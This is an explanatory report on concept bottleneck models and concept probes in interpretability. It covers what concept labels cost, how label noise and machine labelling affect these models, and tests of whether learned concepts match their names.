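# The cost of labels in concept-based interpretability, and how far self-supervision can replace them

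## How concept-based models work and what the labels are for

Concept-based interpretability explains a machine learning model's output through *concepts*, which are properties a person can name and recognise in the input, such as "striped" for a photograph, "about law" for a paragraph, or "bone spur" for a knee x-ray. A common alternative for image classifiers is to highlight the pixels that most influenced the output, but people read these maps badly. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment in which fifty people had to work out whether a classifier relied on the object in a picture or on the caption underneath it. With pixel maps, 52% got it right, about what guessing would give, while nearly everyone did with scores for named concepts.

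To learn a concept, a model usually needs *concept labels*, which record whether that concept is present in each of many examples. It also needs *task labels*, the answers it should finally give, such as the species of a bird. Unlike task labels, concept labels are uncommon. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred papers, notes that early work assumed fully labelled concepts, which real projects rarely have. Much of the field is therefore looking for cheaper substitutes, and judging them requires knowing what the labels are for.

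### The concept bottleneck model

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the standard design, the concept bottleneck model (CBM), in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), though simpler versions for faces and animals go back to 2009. A CBM has two parts. An extractor $g$, usually a large neural network, turns the input $x$ into $k$ numbers, one for each entry in a fixed list of concepts (the *concept vocabulary*). A predictor $f$ then computes the answer from only those $k$ numbers, so the output is $f(g(x))$. The extractor is as opaque as any other network, but a person can inspect the concept values and how the predictor combines them. Most researchers use a linear layer for the predictor, which computes one weighted sum of the concept values for each possible answer.

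Suppose a model has to tell a male northern cardinal from a male summer tanager. Both are red, but the cardinal has a crest and a black face.

| Concept | Extractor's output for one photo | Weight for cardinal | Weight for tanager |
|---|---|---|---|
| red wing | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| crest | 0.1 | 3 | 0 |
| black face | 0.9 | 2 | 0 |
| (constant) | – | 0 | 2.5 |

The cardinal scores 0.9 + 0.3 + 1.8 = 3.0 and the tanager 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4. The model therefore answers "tanager", with a probability of about 0.60 after the usual conversion of scores into probabilities. A user can see that "red wing" added 0.9 to both birds, so it didn't affect which scored higher, and that "crest" added only 0.3 out of a possible 3 to the cardinal's score. If the user looks at the photo, sees a crest lying flat against the head and changes the value for "crest" from 0.1 to 1, the cardinal's score rises to 5.7. The model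 then answers "cardinal", with a probability of 0.91, without retraining.

That correction is called an *intervention*. It is useful when the concepts are easier to recognise than the answer, since many people can spot a crest without being able to name the species. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that, in the standard model, correcting one concept gives no information about the others, so correcting "crest" would leave the value for "black face" unchanged. An intervention also does not show that a concept causes the outcome. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help to predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve the prediction.

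One test used knee x-rays, with the task of grading arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists had graded ten concepts for these x-rays, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. Replacing just two predicted concepts with the radiologists' values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The gain was also large on bird photographs, but it required correcting several groups of concepts. Both tests used recorded labels in place of a live expert, which assumes that the expert makes no mistakes.

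### Training the two parts

Each training example has three pieces: the input $x$, its concept labels $c_1, \dots, c_k$ and its task label $y$. The *joint* loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, adds two terms:

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_C\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

The left-hand term grows when the answer is wrong, the right-hand term grows when the concepts are wrong, and $\lambda$ sets how much a concept error counts relative to a task error. For yes-or-no concepts, both terms are normally cross-entropies, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true value. Before any correction, the cardinal photo has a task loss of 0.91 and concept losses of 2.30 for the crest and 0.11 for each of the other two concepts, so the concept term acts almost entirely on the crest output, the only one that is wrong.

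Koh and colleagues compared joint training with two alternatives. In *sequential* training, the extractor learns from the concept labels first, and the predictor then learns from the extractor's outputs. In *independent* training, the extractor and predictor learn separately, the predictor from the true concept labels, and the predictor receives the extractor's outputs only when the model is in use. On the birds, all three bottlenecks were less accurate than an ordinary network with no concept labels. Joint training got 19.9% of species wrong and sequential and independent training about 24%, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. On the x-rays, all three did at least as well as the ordinary network.

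Interventions reverse the ranking. When the experimenters replaced all ten x-ray concepts with their true values, the independently trained model did best, which makes sense because its predictor had been trained on true values. A joint model with a very small $\lambda$ did slightly worse with the true values than without them, because its predictor had been trained on concept outputs that were far from what their names described. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traces this to the joint loss, which rewards an extractor for encoding extra information about the answer in its concept outputs (*leakage*). Training the extractor on concept labels alone does not reward leakage.

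### Probes and concept activation vectors

A CBM needs concept labels during training. The other supervised approach looks for concepts in a network that has already been trained. Its basic tool is the *probe*, a small linear classifier trained on the activations of one layer (the numbers it passes to the next) without changing the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes and used them to predict ordinary class labels. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block measured. Alain and Bengio also noted that the same method would work for any other labeled factor.

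Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned the probe into a way of asking whether a named concept matters to a prediction. The procedure for "striped" and "zebra" goes like this:

1. Collect some pictures of striped things and some random pictures. In some of their experiments 30 images from a search engine were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network, record the activations at a chosen layer, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets.
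3. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. This is the *concept activation vector*, $v$.
4. For each zebra photo, compute how the network's zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly along $v$. In symbols this is $\nabla h(a)\cdot v$, where $a$ stands for the photo's activations and $h$ for the zebra score as a function of them.
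5. Report the share of zebra photos for which the change is positive.

If the zebra score rises for 80 photos out of 100, the result is 0.8. Two sets of random photos will also yield a vector and a score, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. Yeh and colleagues point out that even then, the score shows only that the concept is related to the prediction, and a concept nobody tested might explain most of the prediction.

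Thirty pictures are far fewer than a fully labelled training set, but a bottleneck has two advantages over probing an ordinary network. The first is accuracy. When Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on an ordinary bird classifier, the probes got 9% of concept values wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. Probes also did worse on the x-rays. A network that never needed a concept for its task may not have formed it in a way that a probe can read. These networks were trained on one narrow task, and the gap may be smaller for networks trained more broadly. The second advantage is control. A direction that predicts "crest" well is not enough to work out how to change the activations so that only the crest changes, which a clean intervention requires.

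### What the labels do

Labels link a word to an output unit in a concept bottleneck model (CBM), and to a direction in activation space in a probe.

If the bird model is trained on species labels alone, without the concept term in the loss, nothing ties each output to a particular concept. Swapping the "crest" and "black face" outputs, along with their weights in the predictor, leaves every prediction and the loss unchanged, so the species labels don't favour either arrangement. They also don't rule out messier ones, such as an output that responds half to the crest and half to the branch behind it, as long as the outputs together predict the right species.

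This matters because people read explanations as sentences. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "this is an apple because it is red". The sentence is informative if the unit named "red" responds to what the reader would call red. If the model's value is "orange" on some images where a person sees red, the prediction may still be correct, but the color words in the explanation no longer mean what the reader takes them to mean. The paper adds that models trained without concept labels can end up with concepts that are completely misaligned with human ones.

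Knab and colleagues distinguish concept *semantics* from concept *grounding*. Semantics is the choice of words: which concepts the model should use and what they mean. Grounding is the link from each word to a pattern in the data. Semantics takes little work, since anyone with a bird book or a chatbot can write down a hundred attributes in an afternoon. Grounding takes much more, and concept labels are used to provide it.

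Labels also change what the extractor learns. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own type of background in training and then shuffling the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species 63% of the time, compared with 48 to 50% for the bottleneck models. A wing colour shared by several species appears against several backgrounds, so the background predicts the concept poorly even when it predicts the species perfectly. Koh and colleagues do not expect every set of concepts to give this protection.

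A label fixes a concept's meaning only as well as its examples do. Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures labeled "CEO" and used it to rank photographs of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, so the vector had picked up something like business dress. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) raise the same worry about concept datasets in general, which are hard to find and often carry their creators' biases.

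### Kinds of supervision

The methods that need less labeling have names that papers use loosely, so they are easiest to distinguish by what a person supplies. In *full supervision*, a person labels every concept on every training example. In *semi-supervised* learning, a person supplies the same kind of label for only a few examples, and most have no concept labels.

*Weak supervision* replaces concept labels with something indirect or less reliable, such as task labels alone, or a written list of concepts and a machine that judges which of them appear in each image. *Self-supervised* learning needs no information about the concepts. Its training signal comes from the data, for example by having the network predict a hidden part of an image from the rest. A person may still name what the network has found afterwards.

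Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, call a model "unsupervised" if it has task labels but no concept labels, as do many other papers. The task labels still guide what such a model learns, but nothing ties its concepts to words. Sinha and Zhang observe that users then have to work out for themselves what each concept means.

The model that scores images against a written list of concepts is usually a *vision-language model* (VLM), which is trained on images and text together. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images and has two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for text. Its score for an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so a photo of a cardinal should score higher with "a bird with a crest" than with "a bird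 with webbed feet". *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes several CBMs that use such scores, or a VLM's yes-or-no answers, in place of human labels. This report uses the term *machine-labelled CBMs* for these; the papers use "VLM-CBMs" or "label-free".

### The datasets

Testing a substitute for concept labels requires data that already have those labels, so most of the research uses a few image collections.

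| Dataset | Images | Concepts | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 11,788 photographs of birds | 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape | name the species, out of 200 |
| CelebA | about 200,000 celebrity faces | 39 attributes, such as hair colour and glasses | predict a 40th attribute, gender |
| Shapes3d | computer renderings of simple objects | 42 values of 5 properties, such as shape and colour | say whether the image shows a red pill |
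| Derma | about 10,000 images of skin lesions | 7 types of lesion | say whether the lesion is malignant or benign |

The datasets differ in ways the table doesn't show. In Shapes3d, the program that drew each picture also set its concept labels, so the labels are exact, but a VLM has probably seen few similar pictures. CUB originally had 312 attributes per photo. Koh and colleagues cut them to 112 and used majority vote to give all training birds of a species the same values, so a CUB concept label often describes the species more than the bird in the picture. Derma uses the word "concept" most loosely, since its concepts are diagnoses, exactly one per image. Anyone who knows the diagnosis already knows whether the lesion is malignant, so all the difficulty is in the extractor. Debole and colleagues included Derma in their 2026 experiments because general-purpose image features separate the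 lesion types poorly.

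## Counting the labels and judging their quality

The labelling bill for a concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a multiplication. If $n$ is the number of examples, $k$ the number of concepts and $r$ the number of people who judge each concept in each example, then people have to make

$$N = n \times k \times r$$

judgements. CUB in its original form has 11,788 bird photographs and 312 attributes. One crowdworker supplied each label, so the total is about 3.7 million. CelebA's 200,000 or so faces, with 40 attributes each, come to 8 million. Asking three people and taking a majority vote would triple either figure.

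Vocabularies written by language models are longer still. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses 892 concepts for CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, and fills in the labels with CLIP. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use 4,751 concepts for ImageNet's 1,281,167 training photographs, which cover a thousand kinds of object. Labeling every photograph for every concept would take 6.1 billion entries, and they filled in only some of them, even with a machine.

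### What a judgement costs

*Learning What Matters* (2025), a paper on choosing training data for vision-language models, puts a crowdworker's time at 10.3 seconds for an image with four or five questions and answers. That is 2.1 to 2.6 seconds per answer. At this pace, with one person per judgement, the hours add up as follows:

| Dataset | Examples × concepts | Judgements | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
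| CUB | 11,788 × 312 | 3.7 million | 2,100–2,600 |
| CelebA | about 200,000 × 40 | 8 million | 4,600–5,700 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 × 892 | 54 million | 31,000–38,000 |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 × 4,751 | 6.1 billion | 3.5–4.4 million |

This pace is only a guide. Deciding whether a beak is "spatulate" or "all-purpose" probably takes longer than answering a question about an everyday scene, but a worker who picks one wing colour from a list fills in a whole group of yes-or-no labels at once. Labelling ImageNet at this pace would take around two thousand years of full-time work, and neither correction would make it feasible.

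Experts can be far slower. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) covers biomedical abstracts, in which annotators must recognise concepts from a specialist vocabulary. A domain expert needed nearly six months to label 300 abstracts, or two to three per working day. The paper's pipeline of language models labelled more than 90,000 for under $150, a job that would take 150 years at the expert's pace. This comparison doesn't account for label quality, and machine-written labels have error rates of their own.

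In medicine $r$ also varies from label to label. In Koh and colleagues' study of knee x-rays, two radiologists graded the overall severity of arthritis, which was the task label, and a third was brought in for the more serious disagreements. If the third agreed with neither, all three met to decide the grade. Two readers also graded joint space narrowing, but only one graded each of the other concepts. The task label was therefore checked more than most of the concept labels meant to explain it.

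The labelling work doesn't end when the dataset is finished. Suppose the users of a bird model ask for a new concept, "leg band". Nobody recorded it, and the existing 312 attributes don't imply it, so someone has to go back over all 11,788 photographs. In general, a new concept requires $n \times r$ judgements, which for ImageNet would take 730 to 920 hours at the crowdworker's pace. Changing a definition takes similar work. If "red" should have been two concepts, red and reddish-brown, someone has to look again at every bird marked red.

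Labelling only a sample takes less work, and some methods choose which labels to request, as Debole and colleagues do after starting from 40 annotated examples. Machine labelling can also be limited to a sample. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) has a multimodal language model label at most 1,000 images per concept, because labelling the full dataset would have taken too much computation. To reduce computation further, it shows the model 25 images at a time in a grid, which is slightly less accurate than showing them one at a time.

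### When the labels pay for themselves

Concept labels can reduce the number of examples a model needs. Koh and colleagues trained a sequential bottleneck on about a quarter of the x-ray data and got roughly the accuracy of an ordinary network trained on all of it. New x-ray examples may require invasive or expensive procedures on patients, while a doctor already looking at an x-ray can grade a few more features at little extra cost. They found no comparable reduction in the data needed for the bird task.

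They also sketch when to expect one. Take a simple case in which the concepts and the answer are both linear functions of the input plus random noise. Let $d$ be the number of input measurements and $s$ the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the answer. With many examples, the excess errors of the two models (their errors beyond the unavoidable noise) satisfy

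$$\frac{\text{excess error of an independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of an ordinary model}} \;\le\; \frac{k/d + s}{1 + s}$$

With 10 concepts and 1,000 input measurements, the bound is 0.1 if the concepts are a tenth as noisy as the answer ($s = 0.1$), and about 0.5 if they are equally noisy ($s = 1$). As the concept noise grows, the bound approaches 1 and the guaranteed advantage disappears. Real networks aren't linear regressions, but the formula illustrates why buying many low-quality labels is a poor use of money.

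### One row per species

CUB's labels were too unreliable for Koh and colleagues to use unchanged. The crowdworkers weren't birders, and where one saw a red belly, another saw a "rufous" (reddish-brown) one. Koh and colleagues therefore took the majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", they gave that label to every crow photograph. They then kept the 112 attributes that held for at least ten species.

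After the vote, every concept label in the dataset fits in a table with 200 rows and 112 columns. The table has 22,400 entries, or 0.6% of the original 3.7 million. Koh and colleagues saved no labelling work, because they needed the full set for the vote, but someone starting afresh could fill in such a table from a bird book. The same kind of table for AwA2, a collection of 37,322 animal photographs, needs only 4,250 entries, since it covers 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes.

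The table can't describe individual pictures. Koh and colleagues mention three exceptions: part of the bird may be out of sight, and its appearance may depend on its sex or its age. Male northern cardinals are red and females are mostly brown. If most of the cardinal photographs show males, the vote marks the females as red too.

Each concept label in CUB is now a function of the species, so a network could predict all 112 perfectly by recognising the species and reproducing its row of labels, without examining the bird's individual parts. High concept accuracy doesn't rule this out. Interventions also become too easy, because replacing the model's values with the recorded ones copies in the species' row, and enough of the row identifies the species. Koh and colleagues limited the problem by using the recorded value only for parts visible in the photograph, and they still call their intervention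 results optimistic. Their x-ray labels don't have this problem, because radiologists graded each knee separately.

### What wrong labels do to a model

Voting removes some labeling errors, but training can introduce others. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, point out that standard training crops images at random. If the crop cuts off the tail, the label "striped tail" is wrong for the cropped image, however careful the annotator was. They also cite an audit of ImageNet's animal photographs which found that 12% of the validation images had the wrong class, and they expect concept labels to have a higher error rate.

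Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the damage done by wrong concept labels. They flipped each concept label in CUB and AwA2, from present to absent or the reverse, with a fixed probability. They then trained the extractor and a linear predictor independently on the altered labels, three times for each setting.

| Labels flipped | CUB concept accuracy | CUB task accuracy | CUB task accuracy after correcting every concept | AwA2 task accuracy |
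|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |

Flipping 10% of the labels lowers task accuracy on CUB, the bird dataset, by 16.6 points, and flipping 40% leaves the model close to useless. Wrong species labels matter much less than wrong concept labels, since corrupting the concept labels alone did almost as much harm as corrupting both. Accuracy falls less on AwA2, perhaps because the errors average out over about 750 photographs per animal, whereas CUB has about 60 per species, half of them used for testing.

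Concept accuracy looks surprisingly high by comparison, partly because most concepts are rare. In CUB, a typical concept is present in about one image in ten, so of 1,000 images, about 100 have it and 900 don't. Flipping 10% of the labels leaves 90 of the true cases labeled "present" but adds 90 false ones, so half of the "present" labels are wrong. Flipping 40% leaves 60 true cases and 360 false ones. A model can score well on average by correctly predicting the many absent concepts while missing the few present ones that distinguish one bird from another.

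The averages also hide that noise harms some concepts much more than others. Park and colleagues call a concept *susceptible* if its accuracy drops by more than the mean drop over all 112, and about 23% are. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model's accuracy on these concepts is 39.6%, which is worse than guessing at random, while its accuracy on the rest is still 98.6%. Mostly the same concepts are susceptible when the experiment is repeated with different random flips, so bad luck isn't the cause. Park and colleagues suspect that these concepts are more ambiguous, and they add that noise makes rare but informative concepts harder to learn. The model's predictions also rely heavily on the susceptible concepts. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the predictor are all susceptible.

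These results come from independent training. Failure is harder to notice in a jointly trained model. With 40% of the concept labels flipped, it still identifies 50.1% of the birds correctly, but its concept accuracy falls to 57.3%. The model can still learn to classify birds from the task labels after its concepts have lost most of their meaning. Anyone who monitors only task accuracy would therefore think it more robust than the independently trained model.

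### What corrections and better training recover

Users cannot fully make up for poor training labels by correcting the concepts later. The fourth column of the table shows the most that such corrections can achieve. With 40% of the labels flipped, correcting every concept by hand brings the model to 53.1%, less than the clean model reaches with no corrections, because the predictor learned its weights from the same bad labels. For one sparrow, Park and colleagues found that the weight for a grey back had shrunk to almost nothing, so correctly entering "grey back" changes very little. Entering a wrong value also does more harm in models trained on noisy labels.

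At moderate noise, corrections work well if the user picks the right concepts. With 20% of the labels flipped, correcting ten concepts at random raises task accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%. Correcting the ten the model is least certain about raises it to 82.0%. With 40% flipped, the same ten corrections bring accuracy to only 10.7%.

Park and colleagues also tried *sharpness-aware minimisation*, a training method that looks for weights $w$ whose loss stays low when they shift slightly:

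$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le \rho} \; L(w + \varepsilon)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the shift and $\rho$ its largest permitted size. The idea is that a solution that depends on fitting individual wrong labels tends to be fragile under such shifts. The gains are modest. On CUB, task accuracy rises from 50.3% to 54.2% with 20% of the labels flipped, and from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% flipped. It also rises from 74.3% to 79.0% with no labels flipped, which suggests that the method improves training in general more than it corrects for bad labels.

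### Treating labels as preferences

Penaloza and colleagues change the loss itself. Cross-entropy treats every recorded label as correct. Their *concept preference optimisation* (CPO), which they adapted from a method for training language models on human preferences, assumes only that the recorded label is better than the model's current guess. For each image $x$ it draws a guess $c'$ from the model's own predicted probabilities and compares it with the recorded label $c$:

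$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(c \mid x) - \log \pi(c' \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi(c \mid x)$ is the model's probability for $c$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the guess matches the label, the two terms cancel and the model doesn't change. If they differ, the loss for a yes-or-no concept is $-\log \pi(c \mid x)$, which is ordinary cross-entropy. So on average, the update is the cross-entropy update multiplied by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for the recorded label.

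Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels pull the model off course less under their loss than under cross-entropy. This guarantee is weak, because cross-entropy multiplied by one half would also satisfy it. When the model gives a label a low probability, such as $p = 0.1$, the pull falls only from 0.9 to 0.81, whereas at $p = 0.9$ it falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The loss therefore mainly reduces the pressure on the model to grow more certain of labels it already predicts, whether or not they are correct.

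The argument for the method is that it gets good results. For the second row of the comparison below, the experimenters imitated realistic mistakes by using CUB annotators' ratings of their own confidence, from 1 to 4. They flipped 10% of the most confident labels and up to 40% of the least confident. For the third row, they altered labels within related groups, such as wing colours, with a probability of 40%. The concept score is the chance that the model ranks an image with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

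| CUB labels | Task accuracy, cross-entropy → CPO | Concept score, cross-entropy → CPO |
|---|---|---|
| no added noise | 75.3% → 80.0% | 0.937 → 0.952 |
| noise by annotator confidence | 73.3% → 79.3% | 0.876 → 0.913 |
| 40% noise within groups | 68.2% → 78.0% | 0.652 → 0.695 |

The method adds no parameters and about 5% to the training time. But in the last row it restores task accuracy much more than the concept score. The model names 78% of the birds correctly, which is decent, but its concept score of 0.695 makes its explanations unreliable. On CelebA without added noise, task accuracy rose from 28.3% to 31.0% while the concept score fell slightly, from 0.873 to 0.857.

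### An unlabelled concept is not an absent one

Some labels are wrong because nobody looked for the concept. In the knee study, radiologists graded most concepts only for patients who had shown definite arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and entered zero for everyone else. That guess is medically reasonable, but it gave most x-rays in the two mildest grades identical concept labels. They had to merge those grades, so their severity scale has four levels instead of the radiologists' five.

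Machine labelling produces such gaps on a much larger scale. Shi and colleagues ask a language model to list concepts for each class, then have an object detector, OWLv2, search each image for the concepts on its class's list. On CIFAR-100, each class's list has about 17 of the 892 concepts, so the detector never checks about 98% of the vocabulary for a given image. If "table" isn't on the list for goldfish, an image of a goldfish bowl on a table is labelled zero for "table".

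People checked 453 concept-image pairs from 151 images. When the detector had reported a concept, it was present 90.7% of the time. They also checked concepts that the detector had never looked for but the trained model rated highly, and 72.9% of those were present. A zero label for such a concept is therefore often false, but because the sample favoured likely concepts, the 72.9% figure doesn't mean that most unchecked concepts are present.

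The alternative is to record three values, present, absent and not annotated, as *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* does, and to leave the third out of the loss:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j \, L_C\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if someone or something checked concept } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On ImageNet, Shi and colleagues got 81.9% task accuracy with zeros and 81.4% with this *masked* loss, so masking did not improve accuracy. But the masked model gave a value above 0.5 to 106 more unchecked concepts per image than the model trained with zeros. When they deleted the unchecked concepts, the masked model lost 0.6 points and the model trained with zeros gained 4.6. That gain isn't available in practice, because knowing which concepts to delete requires knowing the class. Shi and colleagues used zeros in their main experiments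 but recommend masking when labels are incomplete.

Like CUB's class-level labels, filled-in zeros are the same for every image of a class. A concept that isn't on the class's list is labeled zero whatever the image shows, so the extractor partly learns which class the image belongs to.

### Where human supervision enters

Counting only concept labels can understate how much human labeling a method needs. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trains a bottleneck without concept labels and describes part of the training as self-supervision. In the version used for natural photographs, that part compares pairs of images and rewards similar concept values if the two have the same class label, and different values if they don't. People supplied those class labels, so this version could not be trained on unlabeled photographs.

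Six entries cover most of what people contribute:

| Entry | What people supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | a judgement for each concept in each example, or one row per class | CUB, the knee x-rays |
| Task labels | the right answer for each training example | the paired images in Wang and colleagues |
| Class names | the possible answers, in words | the prompts with which Shi and colleagues obtain concept lists |
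| Captions used in pretraining | text that accompanies images | CLIP, and any model built on it |
| Names added afterwards | a word for each learned concept, chosen by looking at the images that activate it | reading the concepts in Wang and colleagues |
| Labels used only for testing | trusted judgements on a small set | the 453 pairs in Shi and colleagues |

One kind of supervision can replace another. Shi and colleagues also trained a version that uses CLIP's predictions instead of task labels, and it reached 74.7% on ImageNet, compared with 75.3% for CLIP. That version still needs the class names, and CLIP was trained on captions. On textures, where CLIP is weak, it reached only 34.7%, compared with 55.3% for CLIP.

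## Testing whether a concept means what its name says

A cheap substitute for concept labels is useful only if the concepts it produces match their names. Most papers first report task accuracy, which can be measured without concept labels but provides little information about the concepts.

### Why task accuracy is not enough

Suppose a network's last layer produces two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and $a_1$ alone separates cardinals from tanagers. We can define two meaningless concepts, $c_1 = a_1 + a_2$ and $c_2 = a_1 - a_2$, and name them "crest" and "black face". A linear predictor can then compute $(c_1 + c_2)/2 = a_1$ and classify every bird correctly, even though neither concept has anything to do with its name.

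Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that many machine-labelled CBMs have a linear extractor followed by a linear predictor. The extractor multiplies the activations by a matrix $W_c$ and the predictor multiplies the result by $W_f$, so the whole model is one matrix, $W_f W_c$, and behaves like an ordinary linear classifier. On a hundred-class version of ImageNet, such models classified more than 85% of images correctly when their concepts were random strings of letters, and also when they were terms from Roman law.

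Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, dropped the words and filled $W_c$ with random numbers. On CIFAR-100, models with named concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random ones. If the activations vary in only $m$ independent directions, $m$ random concepts are enough for the predictor to reconstruct them, even when there are more than $m$ activations.

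Schmalwasser and colleagues also exposed the problem with a test on computer-drawn shapes, for which they knew the exact rule that leads from concepts to answer. One model, which had learned its concepts from very different pictures, classified every shape correctly. When they kept its concepts but replaced its trained predictor with the true rule, accuracy fell to 21%. A model with concept labels from an object detector fell from 100% to 4%, where guessing would get about 3%.

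On CUB, high task accuracy can even be a reason to suspect that a model uses more than its named concepts. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the annotators' labels for each photograph, without the images. The best one classified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while published bottleneck models often exceed 70%. A model could exceed 37.5% using only the named concepts, because the labels are noisy and an image may show shades of a colour that a yes-or-no label leaves out. But the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

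### Concept accuracy

The next step is to compare predicted concepts with trusted labels. Koh and colleagues average accuracy over all concepts, which misleads when concepts are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show a crest. A model that always answers "absent" is 90% accurate, while one that finds 60 of the crests and raises 40 false alarms is only slightly more accurate, at 92%.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Macro F1 |
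|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always "absent" | 90% | – | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| finds 60, with 40 false alarms | 92% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

*Precision* is the share of reported crests that are real, *recall* is the share of real crests that the model reports, and F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

*Macro* F1 averages several F1 scores with equal weight, here one for "present" and one for "absent". Some papers average over concepts instead. Either way, a useless model can no longer get a high score just from the 900 photographs without a crest.

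F1 depends on the threshold above which a score counts as "present". The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), the ranking score that Penaloza and colleagues used, needs no such threshold. It is the chance that an image with the concept scores above one without it, so a perfect ranking gives 1. Debole and colleagues prefer AUC because some models output probabilities and others output cosine similarities. However, several of the averages they report are below 0.5, the value expected from pure noise. Those averages are hard to interpret on the usual scale, though they may still be useful for ranking the models.

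AUC can also make a model look better than it is on very rare concepts. If 10 images in 1,000 have the concept and the AUC is 0.95, then on average about 50 of the other 990 images score higher than an image that has it, so most of the images at the top of the list would be false alarms.

A high score on any of these measures shows that the output agrees with the labels, but not which part of the image the output responds to. This is easy to miss in CUB, because majority voting gives every bird of a species the same labels. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels match the annotators' labels for individual photographs in only 82% of cases. Some mismatches are annotators' mistakes, so a careful observer could beat 82%. Others come from legs and tails that the photograph doesn't show, which a model can predict only by recognising the species.

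Covering part of the image is a more direct check. Saralajew and colleagues hid the body part that a concept refers to, and the scores barely changed in a *concept embedding model*, a variant that represents each concept by a vector instead of one number. They also built a model that computes each concept score from a small patch of the image. With species-level labels, this model often scored body, wing and tail concepts from patches of the head. Covering a part requires knowing its location, which CUB records and most datasets don't.

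### Known concepts in new combinations

A blue jay has a blue crown. Given a picture of a blue jay with a yellow crown, an extractor that responds to crowns should output yellow, and one that responds to the species will output blue. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark of 38,400 such pictures, covering 33 CUB species and 32 substituted attributes in 768 combinations.

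When prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown, image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures at once from the same random starting point, one of the jay and one of a bird on which a yellow crown is easier to draw. They averaged the two pictures wherever they were similar during the early steps, then let them separate, and discarded the second picture at the end. They made 500 pictures per combination and used a question-answering model to pick the best 50. People then checked samples, and the team removed attributes and combinations that came out badly.

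| | Detects the new attribute | Rejects the old attribute | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent CBM | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| joint CBM | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| independent CBM, labels per photograph | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
| concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| people | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

The first two columns need to be read together, because a model that always answers "absent" would score 0% in the first and 100% in the second. Random guessing would score 50% in both. Averaged across the two, the independent CBM (46%) does slightly worse than guessing and the concept embedding model (66%) does better, but both are far below people. The models with the highest concept accuracy on CUB also most often report the attribute that is no longer there. Labels for individual photographs reduced that error without improving detection of the new attribute.

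Bader and colleagues gave six vision-language models a different task, picking one attribute from a group such as all the crown colours. The models picked the new attribute in 39 to 47% of pictures and the old one in 18 to 27%. Guessing would be right 9.3% of the time, and people found the new attribute in 92.4% of pictures.

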